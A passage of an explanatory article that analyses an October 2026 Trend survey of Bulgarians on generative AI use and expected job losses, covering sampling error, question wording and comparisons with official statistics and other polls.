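# The October 2026 Trend survey of Bulgarians on artificial intelligence and jobs

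## What was the survey, and how was it carried out?

In October 2026 the Bulgarian polling company Trend asked 1,002 adults whether they use artificial intelligence (AI) and what they expect from it. 33% said that at least several times a week they use generative AI tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, which produce text, images or code on request. Asked whether AI threatens employment in the next five years (the job-threat question), 75% said yes, though some of them meant only certain occupations and others a large part of all jobs.

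Trend interviewed people aged 18 and over in person between 12 and 18 October. The interviews were standardised, so every respondent should have heard the same questions in the same words. The results came out on Friday 20 November. The fullest press account is Dnes.bg's *“Тренд”: AI навлиза в ежедневието ни, страхът за работните места расте* (2026), and Vesti.bg's *Всеки трети българин ползва изкуствен интелект* followed within the hour. The two articles share whole sentences and are evidently based on the same press release, so neither independently confirms the other.

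Interviewing face to face matters more here than in most polls. An online panel would probably overstate how many Bulgarians use ChatGPT, because its members are already comfortable online. An interviewer who visits in person can also reach a pensioner with no internet connection. However, people talking to a stranger sometimes adjust their answers to sound respectable. It is hard to guess how that would affect the results here, since using AI sounds modern to some people and like cheating to others.

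### Who is Trend?

Trend has been in business since 2016. In *Who We Are*, Research Center Trend reports that it has more than 250 interviewers and 27 regional supervisors, and that it belongs to ESOMAR, an international association of pollsters and market researchers whose members accept a code of conduct. One of Trend's three managing associates is a sociologist and the other two are political scientists.

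Much of Trend's work that reaches the news is political. A typical example is its September 2025 poll on institutions, parties and current issues for the newspaper 24 Chasa, reported in *18% of Bulgarians Believe Country's Situation Will Improve in 2026* (2025) by BTA, the Bulgarian national news agency. 24 Chasa also paid for Trend's 2023 survey on AI. BTA's *Trend Poll* covered that survey, which had 1,008 respondents. Trend also sells campaign strategies and "political positioning" to parties and public figures, as Research Center Trend's *Electoral and Political Research* describes. That business could be a reason to doubt its party ratings, but it is hard to see what any Bulgarian party would gain from a particular number on AI and jobs.

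A pollster's accuracy is easiest to check at elections, because the results arrive within days. Before the 2016 presidential election, Trend financed its own poll of 1,004 people and forecast a runoff between Tsetska Tsacheva, with 27.3% of decided voters, and Rumen Radev, with 24%, according to BTA's *Tsacheva, Radev Certain to Go to Runoff*. The two did go to a runoff, but Radev finished ahead of Tsacheva in the first round.

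PolitPro, a website that collects election polls and scores the companies behind them, offers a more recent view. It gives Trend 69, below Alpha Research (78) and above Market Links (63) and Gallup (59). PolitPro's *Latest Election Polls by Gallup* explains that the site judges accuracy by comparing final polls with official results and averaging the error over all parties that won at least 3% of the vote. An average error of up to one point counts as very good, and anything above three as poor. Trend's latest party figures are not unusual either. In polls dated October 2026, the leading party, Progressive Bulgaria, stood at 36.3% with Gallup, 41.9% with Market Links and 40.8% with Trend. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because pollsters can all make the same mistake, but Trend looks like a respectable company by Bulgarian standards.

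A decent election record is some evidence that Trend's interviewers reach roughly the right mix of people, but it is no evidence that the AI questions were well worded, because the answers to those can't be checked against a vote.

### Who paid for it?

AI EXPO BULGARIA 2026, a forum on applied AI, commissioned the survey. President Iliana Yotova opened the forum, as Vesti.bg's *Йотова настоя за национална AI платформа с акцент върху защитата на децата* reported on 20 November, the day the survey came out. That morning, a short notice in the newspaper Duma, *Международен форум за внедряването и използването на AI се провежда в София* (2026), announced a forum in Sofia on AI in public administration, business and policy, with a greeting from Yotova and a discussion of what people expect and fear from AI. The notice does not name the forum, but it is very probably the same one. If so, the survey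 was material for the forum's own programme, which would explain the delay between the last interview and publication.

This coverage does not name the organiser of AI EXPO or describe what the event sells. Forums of this type usually make their money from tickets, stands and sponsors, and AI EXPO probably does too, though this is a guess. Dnes.bg ended its article on the survey with a paragraph promoting the event and the "informed dialogue" it is meant to start between business, institutions, the technology sector and society. Vesti.bg left that paragraph out and ended with Eurostat figures instead.

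Before interviewing begins, a client with a stake in the results can choose a poll's topics and press for certain wording. Afterwards, it can decide which results lead the press release and withhold those it dislikes. Outsiders cannot tell whether Trend asked questions that the release left out. A client cannot easily change the answers, however, unless the polling company commits fraud and risks the reputation it depends on.

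It is also unclear which answers this client would have wanted. An AI forum gains when people believe that AI is about to change everything, so the finding that 76% expect it to change life and work substantially within five years suits it well. But in the same release, more respondents expected mainly risks (32%) than mainly benefits (23%), and 13% would ban some kinds of AI. A client determined to promote AI to the public would have left those figures out. If the survey is slanted, it is more likely slanted towards dramatic results, since big numbers in either direction help a forum attract attendees. That possibility is a good reason to want the exact questions, but not to dismiss the results.

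### How exact can 1,002 interviews be?

A representative sample is a small group that matches the whole population on the traits that matter, so its answers can stand in for everyone's. Age is surely one of those traits in a survey about AI, since a sample with too many students would make Bulgaria look keener on chatbots than it is. Readers can check a sample against the census if the pollster publishes a profile of the respondents. Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Concepts of democracy and environmental justice in Bulgaria* (2023) includes a good example, from Alpha Research's November 2022 survey of Bulgarian adults. In that survey, 15.2% of respondents were aged 18 to 30, 30.9% were 61 or older, and 33.7% had been through higher education.

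The two articles on the Trend survey contain no such profile. They also do not use the word "representative", although a pollster that quotes a margin of error for a national survey implies that its sample is representative.

The margin of error is the range within which chance in drawing the sample is likely to move a result. Trend gave it as 3.1 percentage points at most, either way. The number comes from a short formula:

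margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of respondents who gave an answer and n is the number of people interviewed. The square root is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the margin of error, and about 95 in every 100 samples would land within that margin of the true figure. For an answer that half the respondents gave, p(1 − p) is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Dividing this by 1,002, taking the square root and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points.

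That is the maximum because p(1 − p) is largest at 50%. At 75% it drops to 0.1875 and the margin shrinks to 2.7 points, so sampling error alone puts the job-threat result between about 72% and 78%. Another Bulgarian pollster, Myara, specified the 50% condition for its March 2025 telephone survey of 801 adults on AI. BNT News' *More than 42% of Bulgarians accept the development of artificial intelligence* reported that Myara gave its maximum error as 3.5% "for 50% shares", which matches the formula for 801 people. Myara also estimated that 1% of its sample represented about 54,000 Bulgarians, which would make 2.7 points nearly 150,000 people.

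The margin of error is much larger for small groups. Among 200 respondents, it is about 6.9 points for a result of 50%. If Trend's sample has the same age profile as Alpha Research's, it includes only about 150 people aged 18 to 30, and their margin is about 8 points. A seven-point gap between them and everyone else could be due to chance.

This arithmetic assumes that the pollster drew people individually and at random from all adults. Hardly any face-to-face poll works that way, because sending interviewers to a thousand scattered addresses costs too much. Pollsters usually pick places first and then interview several people in each. The American company Gallup, Inc. did this for the Bulgarian part of its 2025 World Poll, using a "stratified multi-stage cluster sample" of 1,015 face-to-face interviews (Gallup, 2026).

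Neighbours resemble each other in income, schooling and perhaps their views on AI, so in a clustered sample the tenth interview in a street adds less information than the first. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of interviews per cluster and ρ (rho) measures how alike the people in a cluster are, from 0 if they are no more alike than strangers to 1 if they all answer the same. As a made-up example, suppose a pollster does ten interviews in each place and ρ is a modest 0.05. The design effect is then 1.45, so 1,002 interviews give about as much information as 690 independent ones, and the maximum margin of error rises from 3.1 to 3.7 points. The press coverage does not give Trend's sampling method, so readers cannot calculate the survey's actual design effect from it.

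Quota sampling has a different weakness. Interviewers are told how many people of each kind to find, such as women over 60 or men under 30, and they talk to whoever is around and willing. The totals match the census, but within each quota, sociable and easy-to-find people are more likely to be included. The margin of error doesn't capture this bias, because the formula accounts only for chance variation in a random sample. If Trend used quotas, its 3.1-point margin is more a convention than a measure of the survey's error.

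### What is missing from the published account?

The text of the two Bulgarian articles omits many useful details about the survey. Trend posted the survey on its website on 20 November, according to *Το 76% των Βουλγάρων αναμένει ότι η ΤΝ θα αλλάξει τη ζωή* (2026), a report by the Cypriot news agency ΚΥΠΕ, and some of the missing details may be there.

Both articles paraphrase the survey questions, without giving the full wording or the order in which respondents heard them. Order can matter because someone who has just picked job losses from a list of worries may be more likely to say yes when next asked whether AI threatens jobs. It is also unclear how many worries a respondent could pick from that list, which makes the 44% who named job losses hard to compare with other results.

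Another is the response rate, the share of people approached who agreed to an interview. Refusals do harm when the people who refuse think differently from the people who talk. Say that 40% of those approached agree, that 75% of them see a threat to jobs, and that among the refusers only 65% would have said so. The true figure for everybody is then 69%, well outside the 2.7-point margin, and nothing in the published results would reveal it. (These numbers too are invented. The real gap could be nil.)

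Pollsters usually correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting the answers. If people over 60 make up 31% of adults but only 21% of those interviewed, the pollster can count each of their answers about one and a half times. Neither article says whether Trend weighted its results or, if so, for which traits.

The published results also omit the "don't knows". The answers add up to 90% on how often people use AI, 92% on regulation, and 87% on whether risks or benefits will prevail. The rest presumably could not say or would not answer. On a subject this new, their share of about one in ten is itself a useful finding.

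Neither article breaks the results down by age, education or occupation, which is the most serious omission for a survey about jobs. In Alpha Research's 2022 sample, 24.7% of respondents were retired. If Trend's sample is similar, around a quarter of the people who answered the job-threat question have no job to lose, and the published figures don't show whether they are more worried than people with jobs.

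## What does it mean that 75% see a threat to jobs?

The 75% combines the 42% of respondents who said that AI threatens mainly certain occupations and activities with the 33% who saw a serious threat to a large share of jobs. So about a third of Bulgarian adults, not three quarters, expect broad damage to employment in the next five years.

The 42% and 33% are almost certainly shares of everyone Trend interviewed, because they add up to exactly 75%. Dnes.bg and Vesti.bg both give the 75% first and then introduce the smaller figures with "от тях" ("of them"), which taken literally would make them shares of the people who said yes. On that reading, only 25% of the sample (33% of 75%) would expect broad damage, and a quarter of the people who saw a threat would have given neither answer.

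Judging by the exact sum, Trend probably read out one list of answers with two kinds of "yes" but no plain "yes", and added the two together afterwards.

The milder answer, which 42% chose, is hard to disagree with. Someone could choose it while thinking that only translators will lose work, or while expecting AI to create more jobs than it destroys but hurt a few occupations. The 42% is therefore poor evidence that people expect total employment to fall. The share of Bulgarians who do expect that could be little more than the 33% or most of the 75%.

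People distinguish between occupations when pollsters ask about each one. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,000 people in the UK that April. In that survey, 46% expected AI to replace computer programmers or reduce their number, and 44% expected the same for graphic designers, compared with 12% for doctors and 8% for builders. Trend's respondents may have made similar distinctions, but the published results don't name any occupations.

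The coverage also doesn't separate the other 25% into people who disagreed and people who gave no answer. On Trend's other questions, about one person in ten gave no answer. If the same was true here, only around 15% of Bulgarians rejected the idea that AI threatens jobs.

Vesti.bg changed the meaning in another way when it wrote in its headline that 75% "fear" for jobs. People can believe there is a threat without being afraid. A pensioner, for example, may think that AI will eliminate many call-centre jobs but not worry about it.

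### Why did only 44% name job losses as a concern?

In a separate question about what worries people about the spread of AI, job losses came first with 44%, followed by false information and manipulation (24%), misuse of personal data (17%) and loss of human control over important decisions (15%).

The 44% and 75% figures are compatible because the two questions set respondents different tasks. The job-threat question raises one subject, so respondents can say yes without weighing it against other concerns. The other question makes them choose from a list. A teacher who thinks AI will put some illustrators out of work but is much more bothered by fake videos would truthfully say yes to the first question and pick false information on the second.

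At least 31% of the sample saw a threat to jobs but did not name job losses as a concern, since 75% saw a threat and only 44% named job losses. That is at least two fifths of those who saw a threat. At least 11% of the sample named job losses without expecting a serious threat to a large share of jobs, because only 33% expected one. Some of that 11% may have been thinking about one particular job.

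How surprising the gap is depends on how many concerns each person could name. The four figures add up to exactly 100, which suggests one answer each. In that case, 44% put job losses first, and many of the others could have put them a close second. However, Dnes.bg describes job losses as "one of" people's greatest concerns and the other three as "among" the leading ones, as if people could choose several from a longer list. If they could, the gap is more striking, because over half of respondents left job losses out even though they could have named them alongside other concerns. The exact total makes one answer each a bit more likely, but then nobody would have said "don't know", which would be odd given Trend's other results.

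Either way, job losses lead the list by 20 points, which is far too large a gap to be due to chance. This ranking is better evidence than the 75% that employment is the public's main worry about AI, because the job-threat question did not give people anything to compare jobs with. But the ranking covers only the options Trend offered. Job losses might have scored lower if the list had included, say, "children stop learning to think for themselves".

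### Do the people who see a threat think AI is bad overall?

Many respondents who see AI as a threat to jobs don't expect it to bring more risks than benefits overall. When Trend asked which it would bring more of, 32% said risks, 32% said the good and bad effects would be about equal, and 23% said benefits. Since 75% see a threat to jobs, at least 43% of the sample see that threat without expecting the risks to prevail. That is more than half of those who see a threat.

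The survey also found that 76% of respondents expected AI to change life and work substantially within five years, while only 11% expected no such change. At least 51% must have both expected substantial change and seen a threat to jobs, because 76 and 75 add up to 151. But the 76% figure doesn't settle what the 75% means either, because a substantial change can be welcome. The 76% could include a nurse who hopes that AI will take over the paperwork as well as a copywriter who expects to be out of work.

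The split between risks, benefits and balance is even in large part because people could choose a middle answer. Two American polls from 2026 suggest how much that option matters. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports telephone interviews with 1,397 adults in March. They were asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives, with no middle answer, and 55% chose more harm and 34% more good. Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. In that poll, 52% chose the middle answer and 39% chose more harm. The middle answer probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the polls, since Quinnipiac asked specifically about daily life, but it likely explains a large part.

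Suppose that Trend had left out the middle answer, and that the people who chose it had divided in the same proportions as everyone else with a view. The result would have been about 51% for more risks and 36% for more benefits, which is close to Quinnipiac's. The newspapers could then have written that most Bulgarians expect AI to do more harm than good, without a single person having changed their mind. (The assumption is generous to neither side, but it is only an assumption. People who choose a middle answer may lean differently from the rest.)

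### Are people worried about their own jobs?

The 75% measures general worry, meaning worry about jobs in the country. Neither Dnes.bg nor Vesti.bg reports a question about personal worry, meaning worry about one's own job, so the published results don't show how many Bulgarian workers expect to lose their jobs to AI. Surveys that asked about both found much less personal worry than general worry.

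The King's College London survey offers the cleanest comparison because the same people answered both questions, choosing from the same set of answers. Among 1,215 workers, 69% were very or somewhat worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI. Only 38% were worried that AI would replace their own job, including 16% who were very worried. The gap was smaller among employers, of whom 63% worried about the economic impact of job losses and 45% about jobs in their own organisation.

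Quinnipiac found an even wider gap in the United States, where 70% of adults thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned it might make their own job obsolete. Among the employed, 48% were not concerned at all. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since the first question was about what people expected and the second was about how they felt.

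The gap already existed in April 2025, when 56% expected fewer job opportunities and 21% of the employed were concerned about their own job (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Both figures rose over the following year, and the gap widened from 35 points to 40. Personal concern was 24% in May 2023, so it fell slightly before it rose.

Groups that worry more about jobs in general don't necessarily worry more about their own. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, white-collar and blue-collar workers were about equally likely to expect fewer job opportunities (71% and 73%), but 32% of white-collar workers were concerned about their own job, compared with 22% of blue-collar workers. Of adults born between 1997 and 2008, 81% expected fewer opportunities, more than in any other generation, but only 26% of those with a job were concerned about losing it to AI. Among people born between 1946 and 1964, the figures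 were 66% and 35%. These groups are small, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but general worry is clearly a poor guide to who feels personally at risk.

There are three plausible explanations for why the gap is so large, and polls like these can't separate them. The first is that both views can be true. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who had seen a threat to jobs would be right, and so would the nine workers in ten who had thought their own job was safe. The second is that people know their own work in detail and other people's mostly from the news, and it is easier to imagine a machine doing a job one has never done. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, suggests a third, that people find it easier to predict a tougher labour market than to picture themselves losing out in it.

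Direct experience probably plays a small part in Bulgarians' views so far. Badora (2026) reported in *Is artificial intelligence (AI) a threat to the labour market?* that only 2.2% of respondents to a Polish survey from May 2026 had lost a job or some of their work because of AI.

Some people without jobs still have a personal reason to worry about AI, because it could affect their relatives' careers. In the King's College London survey, half of parents with children under 30 were worried about how AI might affect their child's career. A retired Bulgarian who told Trend that AI threatens jobs may have been thinking of a grandchild's job prospects.

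In the UK, the share worried about their own job was a little over half the share worried about jobs in general, and in the US it was a little over two fifths. If the same ratios applied to Trend's 75%, between 32% and 41% of Bulgarian workers would worry about their own job. In Trend's 2023 survey, 37% feared that AI could replace human labour in their field, which falls inside that range. This estimate is rough because the ratios come from richer countries and differently worded questions, but it is probably closer than 75% to the true share of Bulgarian workers who worry about their own job.

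### How much does the wording matter?

Some people agree with almost any statement an interviewer reads to them, perhaps because they are polite, in a hurry, or have no view of their own. Survey researchers call this agreement bias and measure it by giving opposite statements to two random halves of a sample. In the 1970s, the American researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that 60% of one half agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, while 57% of the other half agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. These figures add up to 117%, so at least 17% of people would apparently have agreed with whichever statement they were given.

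Agreement bias may also affect answers about AI. In a King's College London survey, 28% agreed that AI will create new jobs to make up for those lost. When the same people had to choose between two statements, only 17% chose the one saying that AI will create at least as many jobs as it eliminates, rather than the one saying that it will eliminate far more than it creates. Agreement bias would produce a difference in this direction, but the statements are not identical and this was not an experiment.

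Trend also asked only whether AI is a threat to employment, at least as the newspapers paraphrase the question, and did not mention that AI might create jobs or leave their number unchanged. That should push the result up. Offering two versions of "yes" may push it up further, because respondents with no strong view can choose the milder one as a compromise.

However, balanced questions can also produce large majorities. When Quinnipiac asked Americans whether AI would lead to a decrease in job opportunities, an increase, or not much of a difference, 70% said a decrease. So agreement bias need not be the main reason for a figure as high as Trend's, although Americans may be gloomier than Bulgarians.

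Single words can also affect the answers. In an American experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941, one group was asked whether the country should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and 62% said no. A second group was asked whether it should "forbid" them, and only 46% said yes. Not allowing speeches is the same in practice as forbidding them, but "forbid" sounds harsher, and fewer people were willing to endorse it.

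"Threat" is a harsh word too, and by the logic of Rugg's experiment it might even discourage some people from agreeing. But it is also vague. A person who calls AI a threat to jobs is saying only that something bad could happen, not how likely it is or how many jobs would be lost, so a cautious optimist can agree. By contrast, a person who says that AI is "likely to lead to a decrease" in job opportunities has made a prediction that could turn out wrong.

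The word "threat" does not produce high percentages on its own, though, and people evidently do consider what is under threat. In July 2025 Alpha Research interviewed 1,000 Bulgarians face to face, and according to Bulgarian National Radio (BNR), 32% were concerned that AI poses a threat to humanity, while 36% thought generative AI would benefit it.

The King's College London survey best shows how much results can depend on the question. These answers all come from the same sample in the same week, though the one about people's own jobs covers only those in work.

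| What people said about AI and jobs in the UK, April 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI | 69% |
| AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates | 57% |
| AI is likely to eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years | 56% |
| In five years AI will mainly be replacing workers | 47% |
| Worried that AI will replace their own job (workers only) | 38% |
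| AI will eliminate jobs so fast that it causes civil unrest | 22% |

A journalist could honestly have based a headline on any row. The 69% and the 22% don't conflict, because they come from questions of very different strength, and Trend's 75% and 33% are related in much the same way.

Trend could test how much its wording affects the 75% figure at little extra cost. It could ask half of its next sample the same job-threat question and the other half whether AI will reduce the number of jobs in Bulgaria, increase it or make little difference. With about 500 people in each half, a gap of more than about six points between the share who see a threat and the share who expect fewer jobs would be hard to attribute to chance. The second question would also show how many Bulgarians expect fewer jobs overall.

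## How many Bulgarians use AI?

The share of Bulgarian adults who use generative AI is a third, almost half or 62%, depending on how often someone must use it to count as a user. All three figures come from one question in the Trend survey. Vesti.bg published the answers in full, and the right-hand column below shows the running totals.

| How often people use AI tools | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|
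| Every day | 10% | 10% |
| Several times a week | 23% | 33% |
| Several times a month | 14% | 47% |
| Less often | 15% | 62% |
| Never | 28% | 90% |

Only 28% of adults said they had never used AI, and another 29% use it less than weekly. Vesti.bg reported in its headline that one Bulgarian in three uses AI, without saying how often, which makes it sound as if the other two thirds don't use it at all.

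The tenth of respondents missing from the table are harder to explain here than on a question about the future, because people were describing their own habits. Some may have wondered whether the AI summary at the top of a web search counts, and others may not have known what the interviewer meant. Most are probably not users, since anyone who opens ChatGPT every week would know they use AI. The share of adults with no experience of these tools is therefore likely to be between 28% and 38%.

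### Why would fewer people use AI than have already used it?

Trend also asked whether people were willing to use AI in future if it made their daily life easier or they needed it for work. Of those surveyed, 56% said they were and 34% said they were not. The 56% is less than the 62% who have already used AI, though Vesti.bg took the result as a sign that AI still has considerable room to spread.

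At least 6% of the sample, or about one in ten of those who have used AI, must have tried it without saying that they would use it again. The true share is probably higher, because some of the 56% who are willing to use AI will be people who have never tried it. The same people answered both questions, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the share who have tried AI and the share willing to use it.

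The likeliest explanation is that many of the 15% who use AI "less often" tried it once or twice out of curiosity and saw no point in going on. It is also possible that respondents took the second question to be about relying on AI, which is a bigger commitment than asking a chatbot for a recipe. (If Trend put the question only to people who had never used AI, the puzzle disappears, but Vesti.bg describes the 56% as a share of Bulgarians.)

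The 56% leaves some room for growth compared with the 47% who use AI at least several times a month. These answers suggest that AI would spread mainly through occasional users becoming regular ones. The 34% may be more informative, since these people said no even when offered an easier life in return.

### What do the official statistics show?

Bulgaria's National Statistical Institute (NSI) measures AI use in an annual survey that follows a common EU regulation. Its staff interviewed 8,421 people face to face in 4,258 randomly chosen households between April and June 2025, according to NSI's *ICT usage in households and by individuals*. With a sample that large, the overall result should have a sampling error of about one percentage point either way, or slightly more because the sample is clustered by household.

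NSI released its 2026 results on 4 December, two weeks after the Trend survey came out. In *НСИ: Използването на изкуствен интелект в България се е удвоило за една година* (2026), News.bg reported that 45.3% of people aged 16 to 74 used generative AI, twice the 2025 share.

| NSI's results for people aged 16–74 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI | 22.5% | 45.3% |
| – aged 16–24 | 50.0% | 70.4% |
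| – with higher education | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| – aged 65–74 | 3.3% | 11.8% |
| Use it for personal purposes | 20.2% | 44% |
| Use it for work | 8.4% | 14.4% |
| Use it for formal education | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| Don't use it: no need | 45.5% | 31.6% |
| Don't use it: lack the skills | 9.3% | 9.2% |
| Don't use it: unaware that it exists | 6.3% | 2% |

Students are the most likely to use AI, with 82.7% doing so in 2026. Graduates of all ages have almost caught up with 16-to-24-year-olds, so education now seems to matter about as much as youth. The share of people aged 65 to 74 who use AI more than tripled, but nearly nine in ten still don't.

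Nearly everyone who uses AI in Bulgaria uses it privately (44% of people, out of the 45.3% who use it at all). Only about a third of users also use it for work, down from closer to two fifths in 2025. Work use grew, but private use grew much faster, so a typical new user in 2026 had started using a chatbot at home. Most of Trend's respondents probably had little experience of using AI at work when they judged what it will do to jobs.

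The share of Bulgarians who see no need for AI fell from 45.5% to 31.6%, which seems to reflect a fall in the number of non-users, since the figures appear to be shares of the whole population. Among non-users alone, the proportion who gave this reason hardly changed, from 59% to 58%, while the proportion who said they lacked the skills rose from 12% to 17%. People who felt unable to use AI were apparently less likely to start than other non-users. A training course might help them, but it would do little for the much larger group who see no need for AI.

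### Do NSI and Trend agree?

NSI's 45.3% and Trend's 47% are very close but measure different things. NSI's 2025 release does not specify which period its AI question covered. NSI very probably counts anyone who used generative AI in the previous three months, as the Spanish and Finnish statistics offices do in the same European survey. That definition would include everyone in Trend's 47% and some of the 15% who use AI less often, so Trend's equivalent of the NSI figure is between 47% and 62%.

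Age widens the gap further. Trend interviewed adults with no upper age limit, but NSI's main results stop at 74. Few people over 74 can be using AI, because only 24.9% of those aged 75 to 89 used the internet regularly in 2025, according to NSI. People over 74 make up roughly a tenth of Bulgarian adults, and including them would lower NSI's 45.3% to about 41%.

Timing probably explains most of the remaining difference. If NSI again interviewed people between April and June, Trend's interviews came about five months later. If AI use kept growing at the previous year's pace of almost two points a month, it would have risen from 41% in May to about 50% by mid-October, which is within Trend's range. This calculation is rough, and growth may not have been steady, but it gives no reason to think that either survey is badly wrong.

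### Why did Alpha Research find twice as many users in 2025?

The disagreement between NSI and Alpha Research is harder to explain. BTA's *Bulgaria at European Average in Use of Generative AI* reports that 44% of the adults in Alpha Research's July 2025 survey used generative AI. NSI, whose interviewers had finished only weeks earlier, found 22.5%. The gap of more than 20 points is far outside any margin of error, and Alpha Research's sample should contain fewer users than NSI's because it includes people over 74.

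The reference period explains much of the gap between Alpha Research's 44% and NSI's 22.5%. Alpha Research's figure combines 13% who used AI actively and 31% who used it occasionally, apparently with no time limit. Someone who used ChatGPT once in January could call themselves an occasional user in July, but would not have counted as a user in a May survey that asked about the previous three months. If all the active users and three in ten of the occasional ones had used AI in the previous three months, Alpha Research's answers would roughly match NSI's.

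The questions also differed. NSI counts people who use AI tools to create text, images, code, video or other data. Someone who uses ChatGPT as a search engine might not think of that as creating anything, and so might answer no to NSI but yes to a pollster who asks whether they use ChatGPT.

Even so, the results for older people are hard to reconcile. Alpha Research found that 81% of the oldest generation had never used AI, so up to 19% had. NSI found that 3.3% of people aged 65 to 74 had used it in the previous three months. The age groups may not match exactly, but for both results to be right, about five in six of the older people who had ever used AI must not have used it in those three months. It seems more likely that Alpha Research's older respondents were better connected than most people their age, or that some said yes to be agreeable. NSI's larger, random sample is the better guide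 to how many Bulgarians were using AI in 2025.

In Alpha Research's sample, 36% used AI for personal reasons and 18% for work or study. NSI also found that private use was far more common than use for work or for study.

Alpha Research's poll is a more useful comparison for Trend's, since neither seems to have asked about use within a particular period. The share who use AI at all rose by about two fifths, from 44% in July 2025 to 62% in October 2026, while NSI's figure doubled. Polls by two different firms can't show the trend precisely, but the difference between these increases makes sense if many people who had only dabbled in AI in 2025 were using it regularly a year later.

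### Is Bulgaria behind the rest of Europe?

In 2025, 22.5% of Bulgarians aged 16 to 74 used generative AI, compared with an EU average of 32.7%, according to figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reported in BTA's *22.5% of Bulgarians Use Generative AI, Down from 32.7% EU-Wide*. (The "down from" in the title is misleading, because both figures are for the same year and Bulgarian use had not fallen.) Alpha Research concluded that Bulgaria had reached the European average, but the Eurostat figures, which are meant to be comparable across countries, show otherwise. Denmark had the highest share in the EU at 48.4%, followed by Estonia at 46.6%.

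Young Bulgarians were also behind, with 50% of those aged 16 to 24 using AI, compared with 63.8% across the EU. BTA's *Half of 16-to-24-Year-Olds in Bulgaria Use Generative AI Tools* placed Bulgaria "fourth" in this age group, but that must mean fourth from the bottom, since Greece was at 83.5% and BTA gave figures lower than Bulgaria's only for Poland, Italy and Romania.

Vesti.bg printed these 2025 figures beside the Trend survey. It warned that Eurostat uses a different method, but the bigger problem is that the figures are out of date. The Bulgarian 22.5% comes from interviews in spring 2025, about a year and a half before Trend's, and NSI has since replaced it with a figure twice as high. Readers who saw "one in three uses AI every week" next to "22.5% use AI" could easily have concluded that one was wrong.

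The EU average of 32.7% is just as old, and use has risen quickly elsewhere. Spain offers the best comparison for 2026. INE's *Encuesta sobre Equipamiento y Uso de Tecnologías de la Información y Comunicación* (2026), from the Spanish statistics office, covers the same ages as NSI. Other countries' figures need more care:

- **Finland:** Tilastokeskus' *Tekoälyn käyttö yleistynyt nopeasti* (2026), from the national statistics office, includes people up to the age of 89, which lowers the result.
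- **Norway:** NRK's *Sju av ti nordmenn bruker kunstig intelligens* (2026) reports official figures for people up to 79. Norway is outside the EU and had the highest use in Europe in 2025.
- **Latvia:** CSP's *Mākslīgo intelektu izmanto jau vairāk nekā puse interneta lietotāju Latvijā* (2026), also from a national statistics office, leaves out everyone who doesn't use the internet, which raises the result.

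| Country | 2025 | 2026 | Who is included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 54% | 69% | Ages 16–79 |
| Latvia | 35.1% | 58.2% | Internet users only |
| Finland | 41% | 58% | Ages 16–89 |
| Spain | 37.9% | 54.8% | Ages 16–74 |
| Bulgaria | 22.5% | 45.3% | Ages 16–74 |

In Czechia, more than half of people aged 16 and over use AI, according to Prague Daily News' *More Than Half of Czech Republic’s Population Uses AI* (2026).

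Bulgaria is still last in this small group, but its gap with Spain shrank from about 15 percentage points to under 10 in a year. The gap with Latvia is also smaller than it looks. News.bg reported that 88.1% of Bulgarians aged 16 to 74 regularly use the internet and 7.7% never have, so 45.3% of everyone is about 50% of internet users. That is roughly eight points below Latvia's figure rather than 13.

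Most of the remaining difference from Spain is in work and education. Private use is similar, at 44% of Bulgarians and 48.7% of Spaniards, and Tilastokeskus found that only 42% of Finns use AI in their free time. But only 14.4% of Bulgarians use AI at work, compared with 27.6% of Spaniards. That 2026 figure is still slightly below the 15.1% of people across the EU who used AI for work in 2025.

This may be partly because fewer than a fifth of Bulgarian firms with ten or more employees use AI. Differences in the jobs people do could also matter, since a bricklayer has less use for a chatbot than an accountant. The gap is even wider in formal education, at 22.7% in Spain and 7.1% in Bulgaria.

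## Has fear for jobs grown since 2023?

Fear for jobs has probably grown, but by much less than a comparison of Trend's two surveys suggests, because they asked different questions. In the 2023 survey, 45% thought that AI would lead to job losses, which is 30 points below the 75% figure from October 2026, a little over three years later. Dnes.bg's headline said that the fear "is growing", but its article gives no earlier figure.

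### What did Trend find in 2023?

Trend interviewed 1,008 adults face to face between 10 and 16 June 2023. The fullest account is Bulgarian National Television's *Survey* (2023). Of those interviewed, 45% expected AI to lead to job losses and 4% expected it to create new jobs. In addition, 37% worried that AI could replace human labour in their own field of work. People under 30 worried least.

If the 45% and 4% come from one question, as seems likely, about half of the respondents gave neither answer. Trend presumably offered at least one neutral option, and some people must have said they didn't know. Trend's 45% looks ordinary for its time, since the pollster YouTrend got a similar result in Italy a month earlier. There, 51% expected job losses, 10% expected more jobs and 26% expected no effect on employment, according to ANSA's *Most Italians think AI needs regulating* (2023).

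Hardly any Bulgarians were optimistic about AI's effect on jobs in 2023, when eleven people expected losses for every one who expected new jobs. With so few optimists who could change their minds, any growth in fear since then has come mostly from people who were neutral or undecided.

The press accounts disagree on how many Bulgarians had a negative attitude to AI in 2023. BNT reported one in ten, but BTA and BNR's *1 in 5 Bulgarians believe AI should be banned* both reported four in ten. Four in ten is almost certainly right. In the same survey 19% wanted to ban AI, and it would be very odd if more people wanted to ban it than disliked it. The slip matters, because anyone who starts from one in ten will conclude that hostility to AI has exploded since. (BNR also gives the share who said they knew what AI is as 65%, where the other two have 63%, but nothing depends on that.)

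Even at 63%, the share of respondents who claimed to know what AI was is low for a survey that went on to ask what AI would do to the labour market. Nearly two thirds said news about AI didn't interest them.

### What did other polls find in between?

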